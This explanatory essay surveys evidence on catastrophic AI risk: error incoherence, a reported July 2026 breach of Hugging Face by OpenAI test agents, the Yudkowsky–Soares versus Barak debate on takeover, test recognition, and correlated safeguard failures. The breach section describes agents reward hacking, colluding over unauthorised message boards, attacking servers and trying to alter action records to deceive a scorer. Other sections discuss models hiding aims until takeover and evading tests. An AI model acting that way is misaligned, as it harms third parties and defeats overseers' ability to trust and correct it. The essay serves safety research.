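*Bias* is how far a model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and *variance* is how much its behaviour changes between attempts. Suppose two agents each have to pay a bill of 100 dollars many times. One always pays 110. The other pays 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first agent's error is all bias, because it makes the same mistake every time. The second agent pays the right amount on average, so its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that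 comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family multiple-choice questions and questions about safety, and tested the first three on software repairs. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models take longer on hard questions. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

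Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they seem to have learned to aim for the lowest point before they could reach it reliably.

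The two kinds of error need different remedies. Inconsistent failures resemble industrial accidents, in which no one intends the result, and a second attempt or an independent check will often catch them. When a failure is consistent, it resembles the pursuit of a wrong goal, and asking the same model again will produce the same mistake. Averaging ten independent attempts divides the variance by ten and leaves the bias unchanged, so an error made up of 2 from bias and 8 from variance falls from 10 to 2.8, most of which is bias. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions. They point out that averaging is often impractical for agents acting in the world, because they can't return to the starting point and try again. For example, a company can't average ten attempts to manage its database if one of them deletes it.

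They conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but not this conclusion, because the method needs a known right answer, which a hospital or bank may not have. Kinne is particularly concerned about "epistemic drift", in which a model's outputs stay consistent and pass the usual checks while gradually moving away from the truth. Kinne founded VeracIQ, a method for detecting such drift, and so has an interest in the matter. Testers with correct, up-to-date answers would see the drift as bias, so the objection is strongest where nobody can supply those answers.

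Hägele and colleagues also say that the training objective in their tasks did not differ meaningfully from the intended one. They worry that where the two do differ, the difference will come to account for most of the error as models improve. Reward hacking arises when the two differ, so the study is weak evidence against the dangers that MacDiarmid's team described. The study does suggest giving more attention to badly chosen objectives, as Hägele and colleagues recommend.

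Rare failures are awkward for the measure as well. Suppose that a model does the right thing on a task except in a fraction *p* of attempts, when it makes an error of size *d*. Its average squared error is *pd*<sup>2</sup>, and its bias is *pd*. The share of the error that comes from variance is then

$$\frac{pd^2-p^2d^2}{pd^2}=1-p$$

Inconsistent behaviour doesn't rule out a shared cause or a harmful aim. A model that deliberately sabotaged one attempt in a hundred would score 99% on incoherence, the same as a model that made an equally large slip just as often. If a model with emergent misalignment gives a malicious answer to some question a fifth of the time, it scores 80%, even though a single round of training caused all those answers.

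### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

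Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given these tasks. The agents soon worked out the answers that the scoring program expected. But they inferred from reading about the test that the program would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for a way to mislead it. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

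This can reasonably be called a routine failure with large effects. The agents were trying to get a passing score by an unintended route, which is ordinary reward hacking. In a properly sealed test, the worst result would have been a false score. The surroundings made the failure more serious, as they did at PocketOS, because these agents could reach one another and the outside world. There had also been warnings, as there were at Texas City, where liquid levels had repeatedly risen too high before the explosion. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

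The agent at PocketOS seems to have misunderstood what its key could do, but the agents at Hugging Face recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined it anyway. Better information about the rules would probably not have stopped them. Of 533 agents that METR identified as active on the message board at the time, over 90% quickly took part, though *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* records one that called the activity malicious and refused. The agents influenced one another, so they are not 533 independent observations, but random errors would not have led nearly all of them to do the same thing.

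In the hot-mess study's terms, the breach looks more like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal than an industrial accident. The goal was modest. In their reasoning, the agents mentioned passing the test and helping their "peers", which is far from the hatred and cruelty of the models Betley's team trained. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, their stated purpose was to deceive the scoring program, not people. This does little to reduce the danger, because people also rely on those records.

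The motive for the breach was thus routine, but developers would not want to treat the willingness to cross known limits as routine. Giving agents only solvable tasks and sealing the test would remove the conditions that prompted such an attack, but not the willingness, which might appear again when an agent met some other obstacle.

METR could not establish where that readiness came from. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI systems to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and could not run the main model involved. OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove confidential information from their report. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In July, shortly before agreeing to that scope, METR had called for investigations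 into whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If OpenAI found runs that had rewarded smaller hacks, it could train a copy of the model without those rewards and give it the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment.

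## Whether findings from harmless conditions hold in dangerous ones

An experiment in a sealed environment is informative only if a model behaves there much as it would outside. Most safe testing of AI systems relies on this assumption, because developers make a test safe by removing the model's chance to do real harm. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that the assumption will fail in conditions where a model could cause a catastrophe.

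### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. "Before", no AI system is able to kill everyone or to resist people who try to change its goals. "After", a system could do so if it chose. Readers quoted and debated the argument under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a critical response by a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI. It has five premises:

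1. At some level of ability, AI systems could kill everyone if they tried.
2. Nobody can undo a failure at that level, so developers can't learn from it and try again.
3. A system at that level has an option that no earlier system had. A weak system with harmful aims has little reason to attack people who would stop it, but a strong one would succeed.
4. Researchers can't convincingly stage that option in advance. They would have to fool the system, and only an untested theory of how its mind works could tell them whether they had.
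5. Untested theories about complicated systems often fail the first time people rely on them in a new environment.

If all five hold, success against small failures is weak evidence that the same methods will prevent the large one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a co-worker as dictator of a country. A trial as mock dictator of a town would be a poor test, because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as with some space probes, but only when they understand the machine very well.

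The argument doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. Someone replying to Barak wrote that continuous progress "does not change the need to generalize across" the gap between the two periods. But a method may well generalise, just as, in another participant's example, a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. The specific reason to expect otherwise is the third premise, which applies to systems that already have harmful aims and can judge when to act on them. The chance to seize power would make much less difference to a system that only makes unintentional mistakes.

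The discussion also produced an argument that does not depend on deception. Suppose that training always leaves a small gap between a system's goals and human goals. A weak system with that gap might be helpful, but a far more capable one might pursue its goals so effectively that the same gap would be disastrous. The training methods would work as well as before, but a smaller error would be enough to cause serious harm. Similarly, a ship that steers one degree off course is about 17 metres out after a kilometre but about 100 kilometres out after 6,000. Nobody has measured whether the effects of errors in an AI system's goals grow with its power in this way.

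### Barak's reply

Barak agrees that AI systems could eventually do unlimited damage and doesn't expect them to be safe by default, but he disputes that people will get only one chance. He sees many stages between a model that leaks private data and a disaster that kills everyone. In hacking, for example, a system might first match a top expert of 2025, then a top team, and then the most capable state. Developers could observe at each stage which safety methods still worked, and people would have AI assistance of their own.

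Barak changes the story of Bob to match. In his version, Bob would start as an intern and become a junior worker, a manager, the mayor of a real town and the governor of a province before anyone let him run a country. Bob would have to hide his aims perfectly throughout, although AI systems aren't perfect at anything else. There would also be many Bobs, from different companies, and each would have to pass up smaller prizes and wait for a successor to take over. Barak thinks it far more likely that people would see failures of growing size, though they might still ignore every warning.

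One participant gave an example of how steady progress could produce a sudden change in behaviour. In the example, an AI system's estimate of its chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the system acts when the estimate reaches 23%. For 22 days it behaves perfectly. A cautious company might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, which would provoke an attempt on day 18, when the true chance is 18%. If the attempt failed, the company could study it, but would still need a fix that worked when the system's chances were better. Barak objected that this hypothetical system cares only about escape and takeover. He also thought that if many copies made the same calculation, people would probably detect some of them.

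Another objection is that the systems researchers can study may not be representative. If AI systems learn to hide their aims reliably long before they are able to take over, researchers would catch only the less able ones, which may differ from the rest because they hide badly. Barak agreed that deliberate concealment is among the hardest things to study, but he expected useful insights from current models.

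### A smaller chance of a larger failure

A commenter in the same exchange restated Barak's position as a claim about the size of failures. On this reading, developers would need to have recovered from enough failures of very similar systems by the time a failure could kill everyone, and the largest likely failure would need to shrink at least as fast as models improved. The commenter doubted that current methods achieve this and called them "continuous in probability, not continuous in failure size", meaning that better training gradually makes a severe failure less likely but doesn't limit how severe it can be.

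Three imaginary models illustrate the difference:

| Model | Worst possible loss | Chance of that loss in a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 million dollars | 4% | 40,000 dollars |
| Second | 100 million dollars | 2% | 2 million dollars |
| Third | 10 billion dollars | 1% | 100 million dollars |

The chance of a severe failure falls by three quarters, but the expected loss rises 2,500-fold. If the first two models each run for a year, there is a 94% chance that neither fails severely (0.96 × 0.98). The first severe failure anyone sees could therefore be the one that causes the 10 billion dollar loss.

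Barak's expectation of early warnings looks more plausible if many separate systems are in use. If 50 companies each ran their own version of the first model, and the versions failed independently, there would be an 87% chance of at least one severe failure within the year. The chance would be much lower if all the versions would fail only when the same opportunity arose. Barak replied that he wasn't sure he had understood the objection. He repeated that unsafe methods would produce many bad outcomes before an extinction, with the harm growing roughly exponentially.

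Some safeguards, such as narrow permissions and separate backups, reduce the worst loss from a single decision, which is the quantity *ρ* in Christiano's bound. They work only as long as the system can't get around them, so they offer the least protection against the very capable systems that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

### Models that recognise tests

Models can already recognise some tests. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate at which one model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

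A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a test. Suppose that a model misbehaves on a fraction *m* of tasks when it suspects nothing, and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it recognises a fraction *r*<sub>test</sub> of tests and mistakes a fraction *r*<sub>use</sub> of real tasks for tests, then

$$\frac{\text{rate of misbehaviour in tests}}{\text{rate of misbehaviour in use}} = \frac{(1-r_{\text{test}})\,m}{(1-r_{\text{use}})\,m} = \frac{1-r_{\text{test}}}{1-r_{\text{use}}}$$

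Suppose that *m* is 1% and that the model never mistakes real work for a test. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 0.98% to 0.79%. This looks like an improvement of about a fifth, although the model is no safer. The measured rate is still about four-fifths of *m*, but it would be only a hundredth of *m* if the model recognised 99% of tests.

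The calculation treats all tests alike, but a model may find the most important tests easiest to recognise, because ordinary work seldom offers an obvious chance to escape or sabotage something. A model might also misbehave only when it was sure that nobody was testing it, and it would then pass even the tests it didn't recognise. Models can also behave differently in tests and in use without planning to deceive anyone. The fine-tuned models that Dubiński's team studied gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions but many more when a cue resembled their training data. Forecasts that assume test queries and real queries come from the same distribution would miss such a change.

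Barak, who co-wrote the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, believes that developers can measure and track a tendency to act covertly. Another co-author disagreed in the discussion. As models recognise more tests and receive more safety training, this researcher expects the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall to zero by default and the drop to look like progress. Companies also have a commercial incentive to train away the misbehaviour they see without correcting its cause. They may tolerate visible misbehaviour if a model is useful enough, and the researcher gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples.

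### Abrupt change at a threshold

Tests could also mislead if a system is safe up to some threshold and behaves very differently beyond it. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models this possibility with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how small changes in conditions can cause sudden jumps in a system. For example, a ball in a shallow hollow on a slowly tilting table hardly moves until the hollow no longer holds it, and then it rolls a long way.

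In Perrier's model, a number *α* measures whatever pushes an AI system towards the threshold *α<sub>c</sub>*. It could stand for computing power, the system's degree of agency or the strength of attacks on it, and it varies at random. The loss is zero until *α* reaches *α<sub>c</sub>*. From there on it is

$$g(\tilde{x}(\alpha))$$

where *x̃*(*α*) is the state to which the system jumps and *g* converts that state into a loss. Tests below the threshold record no loss at all, however large the losses above it. Perrier argues that the chance of an extreme loss is then nearly the same as the chance of crossing the threshold, and that the losses have a heavy tail.

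Whether the tail is heavy depends on how the loss changes with *d*, the distance by which *α* exceeds the threshold. Perrier uses two conflicting rules. Under one, the loss grows without limit as *d* approaches zero. Suppose the loss is 1/*d* million dollars, and the chance of *d* falling between zero and any small number *s* is *s*/10. A loss above 10 million dollars then has a probability of 1%, one above 100 million 0.1%, and one above a billion 0.01%. This is a power law, and ordinary random variation is enough to produce it. But the rule also implies that a system barely past the threshold does the most damage and one far beyond it does little, which would be strange for AI.

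In Perrier's worked example, the system's state changes in proportion to √*d*, so the loss grows with *d*, the distance past the threshold. Suppose that *α* follows a normal distribution, that the threshold lies two standard deviations above its average, and that the loss is proportional to *d*. The chance of any loss is then 2.3%, the chance that *d* exceeds one standard deviation is 0.13%, and the chance that it exceeds two is 0.003%. The loss therefore has a thin tail, and would have a heavy one only if *α* did.

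Tests can therefore miss a danger that appears only past a threshold, even when the losses aren't heavy-tailed. Perrier presents a theory but no data from AI systems, and acknowledges that researchers disagree about what *α* would represent. Developers can't keep a quantity away from its threshold until someone has identified that quantity.

Barak does not think that one small extra step of training could suddenly make a model misaligned. The AI system in the book's story changes this way, developing goals of its own during a short final training run. He accepts that problems may get worse as models grow, but expects people to notice. One participant answered that models often look good under light training and begin to exploit their training measure only when developers train them harder.

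### What incident records show

If Barak is right and safety methods are failing, harm from AI should be growing visibly. The number of incidents is growing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, combines public incident reports, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic into an index of incidents. It also builds an index of use from business spending and the numbers of users, messages and units of text.

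| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Incidents, 2023 to 2025 | Rose to 3.8 times the starting level |
| Use, 2023 to 2025 | Rose to 19 times the starting level |
| Incidents per unit of use, 2023 to 2025 | Fell by about 80% |
| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per message, 2024 to 2025 | Fell by about 12% |

The incident rate fell in 44 of the 45 versions that Trout and colleagues calculated with one or two sources left out, but the size of the fall is doubtful. The news media may stop reporting failures as they become familiar, which would make the rate seem to fall faster than it did. Companies that look harder for misuse find more of it, which has the opposite effect. Their figures also include misuse that they stopped. Businesses have reasons to keep their own failures secret. The index covers only three years, lacks some company data for 2023 and mostly measures consumer use rather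 than agents. The comparison of moderation with messages at one company avoids some of these problems and shows a much smaller fall.

Trout and colleagues also think that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, but they rely on examples for this. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 an American solar company was suing Google, saying that false statements in AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families were suing over deaths. Trout and colleagues add that Anthropic's Mythos models, without their safeguards, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. This shows what a misused model could do, but it isn't an example of an actual loss. The lead author works for a company that insures AI risks, and so has an interest in the subject.

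The worst incident on record would probably have become more severe even if the typical one had not. By their index, there were nearly four times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023. With the heavy-tailed losses described at the start, that increase alone would typically make the largest loss about four times as large. Harm per use can also rise while the incident rate falls. It would double if incidents per use fell by 80% while the average incident became ten times as harmful.

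For self-driving cars, incident reports can be checked against official records. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the distance driven every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with media reports in the public AI Incident Database. The monthly numbers were weakly correlated (0.12). The paper also used each source to sort the months into six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

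From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents reported in the media stayed roughly level. The number per million miles appeared to fall, but the change was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274). Abraham and colleagues warn that raw incident reports may make AI look more dangerous when it is only more common.

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, showed a different pattern. After adjustment for media attention and the availability of the software, the estimated number of incidents rose abruptly in March 2022, about a year before the raw number surged, and stayed high for 43 months. The frequency of AI incidents can therefore change suddenly, although the estimate relies on how many programmers had bookmarked deepfake software. It does not show whether individual incidents became more harmful.

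Records of severity are poorer still. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used the 1,498 incidents in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Incident Tracker as of June 2026 to measure how concentrated each kind of harm is, not whether incidents have become worse over time. The tracker grades each incident on ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. Giudici and colleagues note that severity information in such collections is often unreliable or missing. Grades such as "minor" and "severe" also rank incidents but can't be used to work out how many minor ones equal a severe one.

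The public evidence up to late 2026 suggests that incidents have become more numerous but probably less frequent per use. It can't show whether the typical incident has become more severe or whether extreme ones have become more likely.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

Barak described developments that would move him towards Yudkowsky and Soares's view, including a threshold beyond which AI systems behave completely strategically and a new method that reaches any level of intelligence without more computing power. But he complained that their view seems to leave no room for evidence, because they can dismiss every success as belonging to the period "before".

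Some of their sympathisers said what would affect their views. A member of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, expects progress to be continuous but too fast to provide useful warnings. He would be more hopeful if AI systems repeatedly took over a company's data centre, or won its leaders' trust, and people then stopped them, because developers would have several chances to learn from systems close to the dangerous level. Another participant wanted companies to bring failures near zero on tasks within a model's abilities so that, for example, it almost never deleted a codebase or lied in its written reasoning. Someone else warned that this target would encourage researchers to mistake a falling failure rate for a solution.

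| Observation | Which view it favours |
|---|---|
| Failures of one kind grow in steps, and a remedy developed for one generation of models works on more capable ones | Barak's |
| A very severe failure occurs with no smaller failure of the same kind before it | Yudkowsky and Soares's |
| Models behave equally well whether or not they recognise a test, including when they appear to have a real chance to do harm | Barak's |
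| A remedy eliminates misbehaviour in tests but not in use | Yudkowsky and Soares's |
| No one observes any serious misbehaviour | Neither, because safe systems and well-hidden harmful ones would both produce this result |

The Hugging Face breach was a serious failure well short of a world-ending one, as Barak's account predicts. But his account also requires that people learn from such failures, so the breach would be much stronger evidence for it if OpenAI found a remedy that still worked on more capable models with more freedom to act.

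## Whether small failures can combine into a catastrophe

Barak, Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about failures that are large from the start. A catastrophe could also result from failures that are each too small to alarm anyone. Ordinary losses might add up to a ruinous total, one fault might disable several safeguards at once, or small changes in society might build up until people can no longer reverse them.

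### Adding up losses

Imagine a small firm whose software causes 1,000 independent losses a year, averaging 3 dollars each. The firm expects to lose about 3,000 dollars a year and would go bankrupt if it lost 13,000. Its risk of bankruptcy depends on the tail of the loss distribution. The table compares an exponential distribution with a Pareto distribution, which is a power law with a fixed smallest value. The Pareto distribution has an exponent of 1.5 and a smallest loss of 1 dollar, which gives it the same 3-dollar mean as the exponential.

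| | Exponential losses | Pareto losses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one loss exceeds *x* dollars | *e*^(−*x*/3) | *x*^(−1.5), for *x* of 1 or more |
| Typical largest loss in a year | About 22 dollars | About 130 dollars |
| Chance that the year's total exceeds 13,000 dollars | Below 10^−800 | About 10^−3 |
| How such a total would probably arise | Losses of all sizes grow, to an average of 13 dollars | One loss exceeds about 10,000 dollars |

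With Pareto losses, the likeliest route to 13,000 dollars is for 999 losses to add up to about 3,000, as usual, and for the remaining one to supply the other 10,000. Any of the 1,000 losses could be that one, so the chance is about

$$1000 \times 10{,}000^{-1.5} = 10^{-3}$$

Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump. In the version in *Laplace's first law of errors applied to diffusive motion* (2024), the chance that a sum of heavy-tailed terms exceeds a very high level is almost the same as the chance that its largest term exceeds that level. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) tested this numerically for power laws and found that it gave reliable estimates even for totals not far above the most common ones.

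An exponential loss of 10,000 dollars is so improbable that a bad year would have to come about in another way, with a great many losses each somewhat larger than usual. If *n* is the number of losses and *a* is the ratio of the total to its expected value, a standard upper bound on the chance is

$$e^{-n(a-1-\ln a)}$$

For *n* = 1,000 and *a* = 13/3, this is about 10^−811.

The difference affects what the firm can gain by preventing routine losses. If its losses are Pareto and it prevents every one below 100 dollars, its expected yearly total falls by 90%, from 3,000 dollars to 300, but the chance of a loss above 10,000 dollars is still about one in a thousand. If it instead ignores the small losses and caps every loss at 100 dollars, with measures such as narrow permissions and separate backups, the expected total falls only to 2,800 dollars, but a total of 13,000 becomes practically impossible.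 Routine losses can therefore make up most of an ordinary year's cost and contribute almost nothing to the risk of ruin.

However, a single dominant loss doesn't prove that the tail is heavy. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that one term can dominate a large sum even when the distribution isn't heavy-tailed. The imaginary coding assistant's deletions were an example of this.

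If a firm with exponential losses lost 13,000 dollars in a year, it should suspect that the losses were not independent. A faulty update, for example, might have made them all larger.

### Safeguards with a shared fault

Dependence is more dangerous when it affects safeguards. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several components or safeguards together from one shared cause. Suppose that a coding agent's dangerous commands must pass three safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards fail together once in a million times, as with the three refinery barriers. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one fault that disables all three. That fault occurs 0.1% of the time, so the safeguards fail together about once in a thousand times. This is a thousand times as often as in the independent case, although each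 safeguard is just as reliable when tested alone.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the general formula. If a shared fault makes all *m* components fail with probability *π*, and each otherwise fails independently with probability *α*<sub>0</sub>, the chance that all of them fail is

$$\pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^{\,m}$$

In the example, *π* is 0.001 and *α*<sub>0</sub> is about 0.009. Adding safeguards with the same weakness shrinks only the second term, so ten such safeguards would still fail together about once in a thousand times.

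Checking safeguards two at a time can miss the risk that all of them fail together. Suppose each of three safeguards fails 1% of the time and each pair fails together 0.1% of the time. All three could fail together 0.1% of the time, if every joint failure involves all three, or never, if every joint failure involves exactly two. Chen proves that for three or more components, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the components fail together.

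Developers could discover a shared fault before any disaster by testing the safeguards together in a test of ordinary size. In 10,000 trials, the three safeguards with the shared fault would all fail together about ten times, while three independent ones would have only a 1% chance of doing so even once. Developers would have to run every safeguard on every trial, record which ones failed together and include the conditions that trigger the fault. The method would not work if the model behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

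### How often language models fail together

Developers often use one language model to check another, or take a vote among several, so it matters whether the models' errors are independent. They may not be. In an older experiment, Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same software and found that the versions often failed on the same inputs.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. In one dataset of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not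 measure how often two models are wrong together. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, which would produce agreement without any link between the models.

A checker is still weaker if it makes errors similar to those of the system it checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked their errors as correct when it had made the same errors. They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of 60 applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When the firms used language models, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the simulation shows how the minor harm of one rejection can become serious when many decision-makers judge alike.

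Chen measured joint failure directly and found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). If the models' errors had been independent, a joint failure would have occurred only about once in 10^20 problems, even if each model had been wrong on half of them. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of about 2%, which was also too low. However, 17 problems is a small number, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. But when Chen removed the answer choices from 79 science questions on which there had been no joint failure, all the models tested failed on 10 of them. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests may therefore hide weaknesses that models share.

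Hard questions can cause joint failures even if the models have no defect in common. Suppose that models have an error rate of 1% on half the questions in a test and 19% on the other half. Three models that err independently on each question will all be wrong 0.34% of the time, compared with the 0.1% expected from their average error rate of 10%. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested models' judgements about their teammates, found that differences in difficulty alone would make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as expected under independence. Copies of one model also shared habits. Most chose the option listed first when they had no hint about a teammate. Using different models can remove a shared habit, but joint failures caused by hard questions can remain.

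In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection redundancy provides. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. Majority votes among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, or 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the programs came from a single model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The researchers also inspected the code and found that programs failing on different tests often contained the same underlying fault.

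*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found even less benefit from averaging 30 estimates from copies of a small model. Averaging reduced the error by a median of 1% to 2%, compared with 57% to 85% for unbiased, independent estimates. The errors that remained after allowing for the average error on each question were almost uncorrelated. The copies therefore shared a bias, and averaging leaves bias unchanged, as Hägele and colleagues also found.

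Even a varied group can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. The models' majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Redundancy still helps in some cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment in which voting among three programs written by AI agents reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also notes that using models from different companies is weak evidence of independence, since the companies train on much of the same public data. Voting also cannot correct a mistake in the specification that all the programs follow, the kind of mistake behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

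These experiments measured routine errors on exam questions, estimates and short programs, so they don't give the rate at which safeguards would fail together against a dangerous agent. Agents in use can also influence one another, as those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did, and experiments that collect each model's answers separately don't measure this. The results are still enough to reject multiplying the failure rates of several language models as if their failures were independent.

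### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether different methods for making AI systems safe fail at the same time. This matters because many developers now rely on *defence in depth*, which uses several layers of protection so that each can cover for the failure of the others. If the layers always fail together, having several is no better than having one.

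Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- developers' unwillingness to accept the cost of safety
- extreme or sudden gains in AI capability
- deceptive alignment that appears early in training
- collusion between AI systems
- emergent misalignment
- tasks on which judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it
- safety training that generalises in dangerous ways

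They then judged which of these might defeat each of seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
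| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to traits such as dishonesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and their combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

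Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to add to current training, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is highly risky. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because dangerous generalisation is the only clear weakness they share. Dangerous generalisation might make every technique fail except Scientist AI, which developers have little incentive to build because it would probably be less capable than ordinary models.

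Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the entries in their table are judgements, not measurements. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it in the table as safe from both. Techniques that share a weakness also don't always fail together. If emergent misalignment gave each of two techniques a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were otherwise independent, both would fail in only 1% of the cases where it occurred. The counts therefore aren't enough to calculate the probability of catastrophe.

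The analysis is more useful for choosing which layer of protection to add next. A fairly unreliable technique that fails in different conditions from the existing layers may add more safety than a better one that fails in the same conditions. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other ways to limit the damage from a misaligned system, but they consider these methods promising additions because the methods work so differently.

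### Slow harm to society

Christiano's low-stakes setting limits the harm each decision can do, but only when harm is measured against an objective that captures what people care about. He imagined a world in which safeguards force every big change to happen in small steps over thousands of days. Things could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people could not understand what the AI systems were doing. Retraining would not help, because nobody would recognise the steps as mistakes.

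Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between two kinds of existential risk. A *decisive* risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a very capable AI system. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken political and economic institutions, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route to catastrophe that doesn't need a final shock. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument. As AI systems become better at people's jobs and at producing culture, they displace people from important roles. The economy and other institutions then depend less on people, who lose the means to keep those institutions in line with human values. For example, a company has to consider employees who might resign, but it has less reason to once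 it no longer needs them. Each replacement might be a success by the company's own measures, so counting AI errors would not reveal the process.

The objection that slow harm leaves time for correction is strong if society can still correct the harm. Governments can change the law, companies can retrain their models and people can stop using a product. Countries removed lead from petrol, although it took decades. But the argument for gradual disempowerment is that society's ability to correct the harm declines too.

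A simple invented model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that AI adds *g* units of harm to society each year, and that people repair a fifth of the existing harm *H*. The harm levels off when 0.2*H* equals *g*, at 20 units if *g* is 4 and at 30 if *g* is 6. Now suppose that harm also weakens the institutions that repair it, so that the yearly repair is

$$0.2\,H\left(1-\frac{H}{100}\right)$$

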